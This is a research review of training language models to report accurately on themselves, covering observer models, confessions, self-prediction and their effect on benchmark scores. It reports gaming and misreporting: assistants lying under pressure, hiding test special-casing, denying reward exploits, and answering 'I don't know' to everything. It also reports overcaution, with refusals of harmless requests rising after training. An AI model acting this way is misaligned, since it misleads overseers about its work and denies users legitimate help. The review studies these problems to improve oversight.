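But these two models are a poor test of what a capable outsider can do. GLM-5.3, without any special training, scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts. The gap was largest for false claims about being human or running code, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and the two trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63. An outsider can often recognise such claims from the transcript, so the low scores probably reflect a failure of the training or the answer format. The observer's lead of 0.079 over GLM-5.3 is a better,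 though still imperfect, estimate of how much the observer might gain from access to its own weights.

An external decoder that reads activations can also do better than the observer. In a separate test, each method predicted features of the assistant's next reply, such as its topic or first words. The decoder was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the observer, 58 per cent for the untrained assistant and 48 per cent for GLM-5.3. The network therefore contained some information that training had not taught the observer to report.

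### When the assistant drifts

The assistant changed despite efforts to keep it stable. The researchers sampled new replies to 120 of the training prompts and checked whether the old answers about the assistant's replies were still true. About 70 per cent of the predictions about coming replies still held, but only 34 per cent of the descriptions of replies given under hidden instructions did. Many replies had become shorter. The assistant lied under pressure slightly less often, but it had not previously lied on 14 of the 29 questions on which it now did.

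The observer still scored 0.899 on the changed assistant, close to its original 0.907, so its answers evidently did not depend on remembering individual facts from the record. They may have followed the assistant's behaviour, as Guo and colleagues' explanations did, or the observer may have learned general ways of reading a transcript. Guo and colleagues found no coupling in their smaller model with an adapter of the size used in this study, which slightly favours the second possibility. The study's researchers suggest keeping the observer up to date by training it on examples from the current assistant, but they did not test this.

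Training the observer also improved the assistant's answers about itself. When asked follow-up questions directly, the assistant scored 0.892, up from 0.776, although only the observer had been trained to answer them. GLM-5.3's score on the new transcripts rose by just 0.02, so the gain is unlikely to come simply from the assistant's behaviour becoming easier to recognise. The two roles share weights, so some of what the observer learned may have carried over to the assistant.

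An assistant that had learned to deceive could also make its observer less truthful. The researchers therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant. An assistant that lost reward whenever the observer reported misbehaviour might learn either to behave better or to misbehave in ways the observer doesn't detect.

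## What does training for self-knowledge cost in task performance?

Training can make a model's self-reports more accurate, but it usually changes the same weights that produce the model's other answers. An accurate self-report doesn't itself lower a task score, so any loss in performance must come from the training or from the time the model takes to produce self-reports.

### How a cost could arise

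| Possible cause | How it could lower performance | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Facts about the model take up weights that other tasks need | A loss that grows with the amount of training and is larger in small models |
| Conflicting updates | A change that improves self-reports makes other answers worse | A loss even in large models, but none if self-reports have their own weights |
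| Behavioural drift | Further training undoes some of what earlier training achieved | Scores that move in both directions, and similar changes after unrelated training |
| Time and tokens | The model spends computation on describing itself | Slower replies, and lower accuracy only when there is a limit on length or time |
| One reward for the answer and the admission | Admitting a fault lowers the score | Hidden faults or overcautious answers, which separate rewards should reduce |

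Model capacity is unlikely to be the limit in current experiments. In the observer study, the main stage of supervised fine-tuning used about 3.5 million tokens of observer answers, or roughly one token for every 7,800 weights in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Conflicting updates are easier to see with a small calculation. Let *g*(task) be the direction in which changing the weights would improve task answers fastest, and *g*(self) the same for self-reports. A small step of size η along *g*(self) changes the task loss, a measure of error, by about:

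−η × *g*(task) · *g*(self)

Suppose there are only two weights, with *g*(task) = (3, 1) and *g*(self) = (−1, 2). The dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so a step of 0.1 on self-reports alone raises the task loss by 0.1. If developers train on both at once, the step follows the sum of the two directions, (2, 3), and the task loss falls by 0.9, compared with 1.0 for task training alone. Mixing the two kinds of examples can therefore slow down learning of the task without making the model worse at it. If the dot product were positive, training on self-reports would improve the task answers too.

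Drift is better documented, for example in Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments. Some drift may be an improvement, such as an assistant giving in less often, but the changes can be large. After Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain the effect of hints, it gave the same answers as the original model, both with and without the hint, in only about 54 per cent of cases. With a penalty for changing its answers, the figure was 86 per cent.

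### The observer study's benchmark scores

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares the assistant's scores on ordinary tests before and after the researchers trained the observer role. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Its two scores are the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction and the share of individual instructions it followed.

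| Test | Without reasoning, before and after | Change in points | With reasoning, before and after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66.8% → 64.1% | −2.7 | 86.0% → 86.2% | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.3% → 82.8% | +5.6 | 87.4% → 85.9% | −1.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% → 73.3% | −3.3 | 90.0% → 93.3% | +3.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 76.7% → 76.7% | 0.0 | 93.3% → 93.3% | 0.0 |
| IFEval, prompts | 85.1% → 85.4% | +0.3 | 85.3% → 84.6% | −0.7 |
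| IFEval, instructions | 90.2% → 90.4% | +0.2 | 89.5% → 94.5% | +5.0 |

Most of these changes are too small to be meaningful. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem. Without reasoning, the assistant solved 23 of the 2025 problems before the training and 22 after it. With reasoning, it solved 27 before and 28 after. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gain of 5.6 points is 11 questions and the loss of 1.5 points is three.

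The loss on MMLU-Pro is harder to judge, because the paper gives no sample sizes or error bars. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n* is the number of questions, the typical size of a chance difference (the standard error) is about:

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

On the full test of about 12,000 questions, the standard error is 0.6 points, so a loss of 2.7 points would be well beyond chance. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the loss could easily be chance. The loss reaches the usual threshold of about two standard errors at roughly 2,400 questions. These figures assume that the two versions were tested on separate sets of questions. Testing both on the same questions usually makes the standard error smaller, by an amount that depends on how many answers changed.

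Even if the loss is real, the assistant may not have lost knowledge. Its replies had often become shorter during training, so it may have written out less of its working when reasoning was off. That would explain why the loss disappears when reasoning is on. But the same change should also have lowered the GPQA Diamond score without reasoning, and that score went up.

The 5-point gain in individual instructions followed is probably an error. IFEval's standard version has 541 prompts containing 834 instructions. If the assistant failed 15.4 per cent of the prompts, it failed about 83 of them, each with at least one instruction it didn't follow. That is at least about 10 per cent of the instructions, so it can't have followed 94.5 per cent unless the researchers scored prompts and instructions by different standards.

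To prevent a loss in performance, the researchers also alternated observer training with on-policy distillation during both main stages of training. In on-policy distillation, the model writes replies and learns to give each word the probability that the original model would have given it. The researchers report no benchmark scores for an observer trained without distillation. The table is therefore evidence that developers can keep the loss small, but it doesn't establish how large the loss would be without distillation. Distillation also takes computation that developers could have spent on improving the assistant.

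### A clearer loss on maths and truthfulness

Guo and colleagues ran a similar check on two versions of Qwen3-8B that had learned to explain their own behaviour. One learned to explain the effect of hints and also trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and assistants. The other learned to explain when it would refuse a request and also trained on FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web pages. Training penalised both models for changing their original answers on the explanation tasks.

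| Test | Original model | Hint explanations and WildChat | Refusal explanations and FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.5% | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.1% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | 68.1% | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 73.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 54.5% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
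| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.3% | 85.6% | 82.6% |

The second version lost 6.7 points on TruthfulQA and 4.6 on GSM8K. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so it solved 61 fewer. That drop is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The first version solved 22 fewer, which could be chance.

This is one of the clearest losses in research on training models to describe themselves, but the self-description may not have caused it. Training on FineWeb could plausibly have done so instead, because web pages repeat many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests and seldom contain worked solutions to school maths problems. Separating the two causes would have required one copy of the model trained only on FineWeb and another trained only on the refusal explanations. Either cause could also explain the gains on Winogrande in both versions.

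The first version's MMLU score stayed near the original model's, but it probably would have done so even if the model's general knowledge had suffered. Guo and colleagues built the hint task from MMLU's test questions and used nine tenths of them for training. The labels were the original model's own answers, not the correct ones, and the penalty kept the model close to those answers.

In Damani and colleagues' calibration experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks likewise fell most in the version with the warm-up stage. In both studies, the model whose performance fell more had learned to imitate text from outside sources. Ordinary forgetting could explain this, so the drops may not reflect a conflict between self-knowledge and performance. However, the model trained on WildChat, which is also outside text, lost little performance.

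Other work offers only indirect evidence. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. The reward depended on the self-report and its format. All three models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the main results don't compare their scores on ordinary tasks before and after training.

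Zeng and colleagues usually took the correct self-reports from the model as it was before training, assuming that small added weights would preserve most of its behaviour. They tested this by periodically recalculating the correct self-reports from the current model, and found no significant difference in the results. This suggests that changes in the model's behaviour during training did little harm to the self-reports. The test doesn't show whether the models became worse at mathematics or programming.

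It's also unclear how much self-knowledge this training added. When Llama and Qwen predicted each other's behaviour, the stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's answers better than Llama itself could. The training may have partly taught general knowledge about how language models respond to prompts, and learning that might affect task performance differently from learning facts specific to one model.

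### When one reward covers the answer and the admission

Suppose an assistant writes a program that passes its tests only because it has special cases for the test inputs. A grader who doesn't notice gives the program 8 out of 10. If the assistant discloses the special cases, the same grader gives the whole reply 3. Training on these scores teaches the assistant to hide the fault.

Giving more weight to honesty could create the opposite problem. If the grader took off points for every fault, whether or not the assistant admitted it, the assistant might avoid difficult approaches that are likely to have faults. It could score well with a simple program that handles only half the cases and has few faults to admit.

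*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025 by Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, studied a different arrangement. According to *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the model gives its answer first and then writes a confession, a self-report rewarded for honesty independently of the answer. In the example, the program would still get 8 points, and the assistant would get a separate reward for admitting how it passed the tests, so it would no longer gain anything by denying it.

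Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, credit the confessions study with a low rate of false negatives (misbehaviour that the model doesn't confess). But they point out that the method trains the same weights the model uses for its normal work. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to hide a fault, but an update that improves the confession can still change later answers. They present a resulting loss of performance as a theoretical possibility.

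Giving the model a separate place for its self-report may not be enough if the reward doesn't change. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* studied a model that was prompted to write a record alongside its answer but not trained to report honestly, and found that the record mirrored the answer's prose.

### What happens when the answers get the reward too

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, show what can happen when a reward for accurate self-description also acts on behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to state a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately recorded its replies to such requests. Copies of the model then judged whether each reply fitted the rule. If *y* is the reply, *e* is the stated rule and φ is the score for how well they fit, training changes the weights in the average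 direction of:

φ × [∇ log π(*y*) + ∇ log π(*e*)]

Here π(*y*) and π(*e*) are the probabilities the model gives to the reply and the rule, and ∇ is the direction that increases them fastest. The first term changes the behaviour to fit the rule, and the second changes the rule to fit the behaviour. The researchers could train with either term or both.

Training with the second term alone made the rules much more informative. Another model used them to write requests that Llama should refuse, and Llama refused 36 per cent of these before the training and 92 per cent after it. Llama also refused 1 per cent of harmless requests from real users before training. This rose to 3 per cent with the second term alone, which the researchers describe as unchanged, 7 per cent with both terms, and 10 per cent with the first term alone.

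Each extra refusal makes the model slightly less helpful, but developers might accept this because the training that raised refusals of harmless requests to 10 per cent also reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent. The comparison between training only the rules and training behaviour doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The researchers penalised changes in behaviour when training only the rules, and added ordinary instruction-following examples when training behaviour to stop the model from refusing everything. Without such measures, a model could get a perfect score by saying that it refuses every request and then doing so.

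Pres and colleagues also report that every version's accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62 per cent. They used only 200 questions, so two points is four questions. The formula above gives a standard error of almost 5 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

They warn of another cost, which MMLU might not detect. Rewarding a model for behaving as it says it does may discourage methods that work well but are hard to put into words. Claude's two-pathway method of adding numbers is a possible example, since it gave the right total even though Claude described the method taught in school. If training had rewarded Claude for matching its method to its description, it could have learned to describe its real method, or it could have switched to the school method. Switching would do no harm in a two-digit sum, but it might in a task where the best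 method has no simple description. Training only the explanation avoids rewarding such a switch.

### A confession can contain only what the model knows

Separate rewards remove a reason to misreport, but they don't supply missing information, so a sincere confession can still be wrong.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested how much a model's own beliefs matter when it learns to admit mistakes. The researchers chose questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70 per cent of the time. They took this as a sign that the model believed it. Some copies of the model learned to call that answer wrong and the correct answer right. Others learned the reverse, which was false but matched the model's apparent belief.

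Training on true admissions that contradicted the models' beliefs mostly failed to make them more honest elsewhere. Training on false admissions that matched their beliefs worked much better, though not as well as training on admissions that were both true and believed. The models seem to have learned to report their beliefs rather than to discover which ones were wrong.

If training only makes a model willing to say what it already knows about itself, it may need only a small change to the weights, and a small loss in task performance would be unsurprising. Teaching a model new facts about its own behaviour could require more training and change the weights more, so a developer can't assume that the loss will be the same.

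### Moving the self-report to separate weights

Dietz and colleagues avoid the conflict over shared weights by training a separate adapter that stays off while the assistant answers. They then switch it on to review the reply, and remove the review before the conversation continues. The assistant's answers are therefore the same as they would have been without the training.

Dietz and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward and to deny doing so. With the adapter off, the model never admitted exploiting them. With the adapter on, the best version flagged 96.6 per cent of the affected replies and cleared 95.3 per cent of the normal ones. An ordinary copy of Llama, which had never learned the invented flaws, flagged only 46.1 per cent of the affected replies. They trained each version once, so they couldn't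 measure how much the results vary between training runs.

The most accurate versions needed extra computation. They had the adapter on while the model reread the whole conversation, so they couldn't reuse the calculations the assistant had already made. Another design reused those calculations by keeping the adapter off until the review began, but its average accuracy on affected and normal replies was 85 to 87 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the most accurate versions.

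Self-knowledge stored in an adapter can neither lower nor raise the quality of the assistant's answers while the adapter is switched off. For example, if the adapter contains the knowledge that the assistant often gets dates wrong, the assistant won't use that knowledge to decide when to look up a date.

The observer role takes time only when someone consults it. Reinforcement learning lengthened its reasoning from about 600 to 1,700 tokens, which was not worthwhile because its immediate answers were more accurate. A confession after every answer, by contrast, would lengthen every exchange. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a 500-token self-report would leave 1,500 for the task, and accuracy could fall even if the model were just as capable.

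### An experiment that could measure the cost

Researchers could test whether self-knowledge itself lowers task performance by training copies of the same model with equal amounts of computation. Questions about the model's measured behaviour would make up 0, 5, 20 or 50 per cent of the training examples, and the rest would be ordinary tasks. A matching set of copies would get the same questions about a *different* model, with answers based on that model's behaviour.

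If both sets of copies lost the same amount of performance, the loss would come from having fewer ordinary examples or from training on this type of question. If the copies trained on facts about themselves lost more, learning self-knowledge would itself reduce performance. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would test whether limited capacity is the cause, and putting the self-reports in a separate adapter would test whether conflicting updates are. The experiment would also need versions with and without a penalty for changing the original answers, since the observer study measured benchmark scores only with such a penalty.

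The tests would have to be large. If both copies answer the same questions, the number needed is about:

*n* = 7.8 × *d* / δ²

Here *d* is the share of questions that only one of the two copies gets right, and δ is the loss the researchers want to detect. The factor 7.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real loss of size δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If *d* is 10 per cent, detecting a loss of 3 percentage points would take about 870 questions, and a loss of 1 point would take about 7,800. The observer study used 60 AIME problems, far fewer than either number.

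Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can give different scores. Finally, the researchers would have to check that the copies had learned to predict themselves better than a trained outsider could. Otherwise, unchanged task scores would be weak evidence that self-knowledge doesn't lower task performance.

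## Can self-modelling improve task performance?

Training for self-knowledge might also make a model better at its tasks. The relevant ability is self-modelling, which means forming an internal representation of one's own states or behaviour, whether or not one can put it into words. A network that has to predict its own states may organise them more simply, and simpler networks often do better on new examples. An agent can use a model of itself to plan, by working out what it could do before it tries. A system that can predict whether it will succeed can put its effort where it makes a difference.

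Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 problems right on the first attempt and has time for 50 second attempts. A second attempt corrects a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, but replaces a right answer with a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If the system picks 50 problems at random, it retries about 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones. It gains six and loses three, for a total of 63. If it can identify the 40 wrong answers, it retries only those and gains 12, for a total of 72.

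*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a case of this kind. A model had to work out the resistance of a network of 20 identical resistors from a diagram. It misread the diagram and answered 4*R*, where *R* is the resistance of one resistor. A retry signal based on the model's confidence was 0.85, above the threshold, so the system tried again. The second attempt gave the correct answer, 2*R*, the signal fell to 0.55, and the system stopped. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration, and a system that always tried twice would also have reached the correct answer, but would use more compute on easy problems.

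If self-modelling raises scores in these ways, task reward gives a model some incentive to develop it, but still no incentive to report on itself truthfully. The resistor system would score just as well if it used the model's uncertainty to decide when to retry and then told the user it was certain.

Training for correct answers may also give a model only a weak incentive to develop self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 42.86 to 44.17 per cent, but its ability to tell which questions it could answer hardly changed. Measured as *d*′, where 0 means no ability, this ability rose from 0.20 to 0.24. If a model claims to know the answers to half the questions it gets wrong, a *d*′ of 0.20 means it claims to know the answers to 58 per cent of those it gets right,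 and 0.24 means 59 per cent.

### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave small classification networks a second task. Besides classifying each input, the network had to predict the activations in one or more of its own layers. Training minimised a combined loss:

*L* = *w*₁ × *L*(task) + *w*₂ × (1/*n*) Σ (*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

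Here *L*(task) is the classification loss, *a*ᵢ is the actual activation of unit *i*, *â*ᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and *n* is the number of units the network predicts. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each task.

Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 for half of the images and 5 for the other half, and the network always predicts 4, so the squared error is 1. If training moves the two activations to 3.9 and 4.1, the error falls to 0.01 even though the prediction is the same. The classification loss limits this effect, because activations must still differ enough between images to tell them apart.

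Premakumar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether networks would simplify themselves like this, and they did not predict any gain in accuracy. They measured complexity in two ways, after removing the outputs that predicted activations. One was the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. A narrower spread means more weights are close to zero, so some inputs can have almost no effect on the output.

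The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), reflects roughly how many weights need particular values. The weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, and λ is the RLCT. If the loss is *u*² + *v*², where *u* and *v* are the only two weights, these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *u*², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. The second network is simpler because *v* can take any value. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most real networks, so the researchers estimated it by sampling around the trained weights. They chose the sampler's settings partly by inspecting the resulting curves.

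| Task | Network | Complexity with self-modelling | Accuracy with self-modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | Lower on both measures | Hardly changed from nearly 100%, but the two smallest networks failed at the highest values of *w*₂ |
| Recognising objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, a standard image network | Lower on both measures | No improvement |
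| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | Word representations and one hidden layer | Lower on both measures | Slightly higher, especially at the larger value of *w*₂ |

The researchers trained each version ten times and graphed the sizes of these effects. Increasing *w*₂ generally reduced the RLCT further. But in the digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units, setting *w*₂ to 20 or 50 stopped the network from learning the digits properly. Larger networks still learned them at the same settings, which fits the idea that self-modelling can reduce performance when capacity is limited.

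The experiments don't show that it matters whether a network predicts its own activations or something else. In the digit networks, the final layer takes the hidden layer as input and has to output that layer's activations, so it could in principle copy them. The comparison networks had no second task. A useful control would have been a network that predicted a different network's activations. If that produced the same simplification, the cause would be the extra task rather than self-modelling.

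### Reasoning models that predict their own success

Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models*, tested self-prediction in language models and measured accuracy directly. They started with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same problem and training reinforces the better ones. In a separate response to each problem, their model also predicted how many of its attempts would succeed, how long a correct solution would be, and which mathematical ideas it would use. They compared these predictions with 16 attempts.

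The reward for a prediction is the average of three scores. If *d* is the actual share of correct attempts and *d̂* is the predicted share, the first score is:

0.01^|*d̂* − *d*|

The second is 1 if the predicted length is within the range of lengths of the correct attempts, and 0 otherwise. The third is the share of the listed ideas that appear in more correct attempts than incorrect ones. Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts succeed and the model predicted 12. The first score is 0.01^0.25, or about 0.32. If the predicted length is in range and three of the four listed ideas appear mostly in correct attempts, the reward is (0.32 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.69.

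A model could get a perfect first score by failing every problem and predicting failure. Something similar happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, where a model rewarded only for agreement between its claims about its knowledge and its answers learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this by also rewarding correct attempts.

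| Model and training method | Tests | Average accuracy without self-prediction | With self-prediction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Six in maths | 51.04% | 54.20% | 3.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO (a variant of GRPO) | Six in maths | 45.98% | 48.56% | 2.58 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | Six in maths | 56.69% | 58.08% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | Five in logic | 69.96% | 71.05% | 1.09 |
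| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | Four in science | 58.46% | 59.54% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | Four in coding | 63.34% | 63.91% | 0.57 |

The paper's headline figures are larger because they are relative gains. Its "19.3% gain" on the 2025 AIME competition is a rise from 22.18 to 26.46 per cent, or a little over one extra problem out of 30. Still, the gains are consistent across tests, with no sign in these results that learning to predict itself made the model worse at reasoning.

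Predicting takes extra computation during training. The predictions averaged 2,293 tokens and the solutions 6,251, so the model wrote about 37 per cent more text. Kim and colleagues offset some of this extra computation by using the predictions to direct training. A problem provides no training signal for GRPO if every attempt gets the same score, so a second version of their method skipped problems that the model confidently predicted it would always or never solve. It also stopped any attempt that reached twice the predicted length, and added the predicted ideas to the prompt as hints.

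This version trained in 34.9 hours instead of 52.5, while average accuracy on four of the maths tests fell only from 56.11 to 55.67 per cent. It reached ordinary GRPO's accuracy 1.28 times faster than GRPO did. The predictions were useful despite being far from perfect. On a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.49 for identifying problems to skip and 0.84 for identifying attempts that would fail.

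It is less clear that self-knowledge caused the gain in accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that, of the three kinds of prediction, predicting the mathematical ideas accounted for over two thirds of the improvement. Knowing that a problem calls for modular arithmetic is knowledge about the problem, which any good mathematician could have. Predicting the success rate and the length, which depend more on the particular model, contributed much less.

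*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, a later version of the paper that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds that the model at first underestimated the length of its solutions, and that its accuracy rose rapidly as these estimates increased. The researchers infer that better self-prediction improves performance. The timing also fits the reverse explanation, that getting better at maths makes it easier for a model to predict its own solutions. A better test would reward one copy of the model for predicting its own attempts and give another copy the same reward for predicting a different model's attempts. If both improved equally, the gain would come from thinking about what problems require.

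*Metacognition as Reward* (2026) focuses even more on knowledge of the problem. It scores the model on its final answer, on whether it follows its own plan, and on whether it lists the knowledge the problem requires, as judged against a reference list. It penalises a model that reaches the answer without following its plan. This could make written plans more accurate, but it could also discourage the model from using a better method it finds along the way.

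### Agents that model their bodies or attention

The value of a self-model is easier to see in a robot. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that built a model of its own body's structure by moving and reading its sensors, then used the model to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait. Walking favours an accurate self-model, because a robot that plans with a wrong model of its legs is likely to walk badly.

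A network can also model its own attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each part of the input affects the result. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, one of Premakumar's co-authors, argues that the brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of it, called an attention schema. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared artificial agents with and without such a schema. Agents with a schema were more accurate at classifying what other agents were attending to, and their own attention was easier for others to classify. Pairs of agents that had to predict each other to paint a scene together also did better with a schema.

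These gains were specific to tasks that involved judging another agent's attention, and making the network more complex in other ways did not produce them. That is a stronger control than Premakumar and colleagues used. The result also fits their suggestion that a network which learns to predict itself becomes easier for others to predict. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary results in the same direction, with the best performance from agents that used the schema to control their own attention. According to Premakumar and colleagues' summary of that study, the schema helped only modestly when an agent worked alone and much more when agents had to cooperate. So it is uncertain how much a similar self-model would help an assistant solve a maths problem by itself.

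### When predicting one's own states hurts

Reinforcement-learning researchers have used a related method for years and have found mixed results. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to walk and handle objects. Their method, REPPO, includes a network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. Part of this network, the encoder φ, turns the current situation *x* and action *a* into a list of numbers. An added predictor *f* has to forecast the next list, and training adds this loss to the ordinary one:

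|*f*(φ(*xₜ*, *aₜ*)) − φ(*xₜ*₊₁, *aₜ*₊₁)|²

Of all the components they tested, this one had the most varied effect across environments. It was crucial for learning in some and made performance worse in others. On average, it mattered little when the robots collected about 131,000 steps of experience between updates, and more when they collected about 33,000.

Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that the extra loss helps when the reward carries little information. A robot rewarded only for finishing a task learns almost nothing from most of its movements, but it can learn from every step by predicting what comes next. When the reward is already informative, updates from the extra loss may conflict with those the task needs. Such conflicts can also lower a language model's scores.

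If the conjecture is right, it might explain why self-prediction helped Kim and colleagues' models, since a model working on a maths problem gets only one right-or-wrong score for thousands of tokens of reasoning. But REPPO's predictions concern the environment as much as the agent. A robot's next internal state depends on where its foot lands, so a network that predicts that state well may mostly have learned the physics of the environment.

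### Why predicting activations differs from self-description

A network that predicts its own activations produces a list of numbers, such as 3.7 for unit 40. A language model could learn to do this accurately and still be unable to describe what unit 40 represents. The numbers also describe a single run of the network, whereas a user who asks how often an assistant abandons correct answers is asking about many conversations.

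The benefit may not require the network to keep its self-model. Premakumar and colleagues found that their networks were simpler after they removed the outputs that predicted activations. A developer could therefore use self-prediction to simplify a model during training, then delete the predictor and release an assistant with no more self-knowledge than before. Researchers could check for a wider effect by adding a self-prediction loss to a language model's training, then testing whether its self-reports are more accurate than its answers about AI assistants in general.

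A model trained to predict its own success may learn something else. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, their chance of getting it right. Before training, the models' verbal estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on new topics. But the trained estimates came from a probe on the network's activations, so the improvement reflects both the training and the switch away from verbal estimates. The added weights also left the network unable to answer the questions, so they had to measure accuracy on the original model.

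On topics far from the training data, the estimates mostly followed the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favours one answer over the others:

consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*

*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the *M* options, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97 per cent to one of four options and 1 per cent to each of the rest. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. If that option is wrong, the model has only a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly.

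Yax and colleagues found this pattern in the medical questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On many questions where the model repeatedly chose the same wrong answer, it predicted a high chance of success. In arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics more closely, the estimates correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later, and their ability to track accuracy did not extend far beyond the training topics.

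Knowing how consistent its answers are could still help a system direct its effort. If its answers vary, it can sample several and choose the most common one. But if it reliably gives the same wrong answer, knowing that it is consistent gives it no reason to look the answer up.
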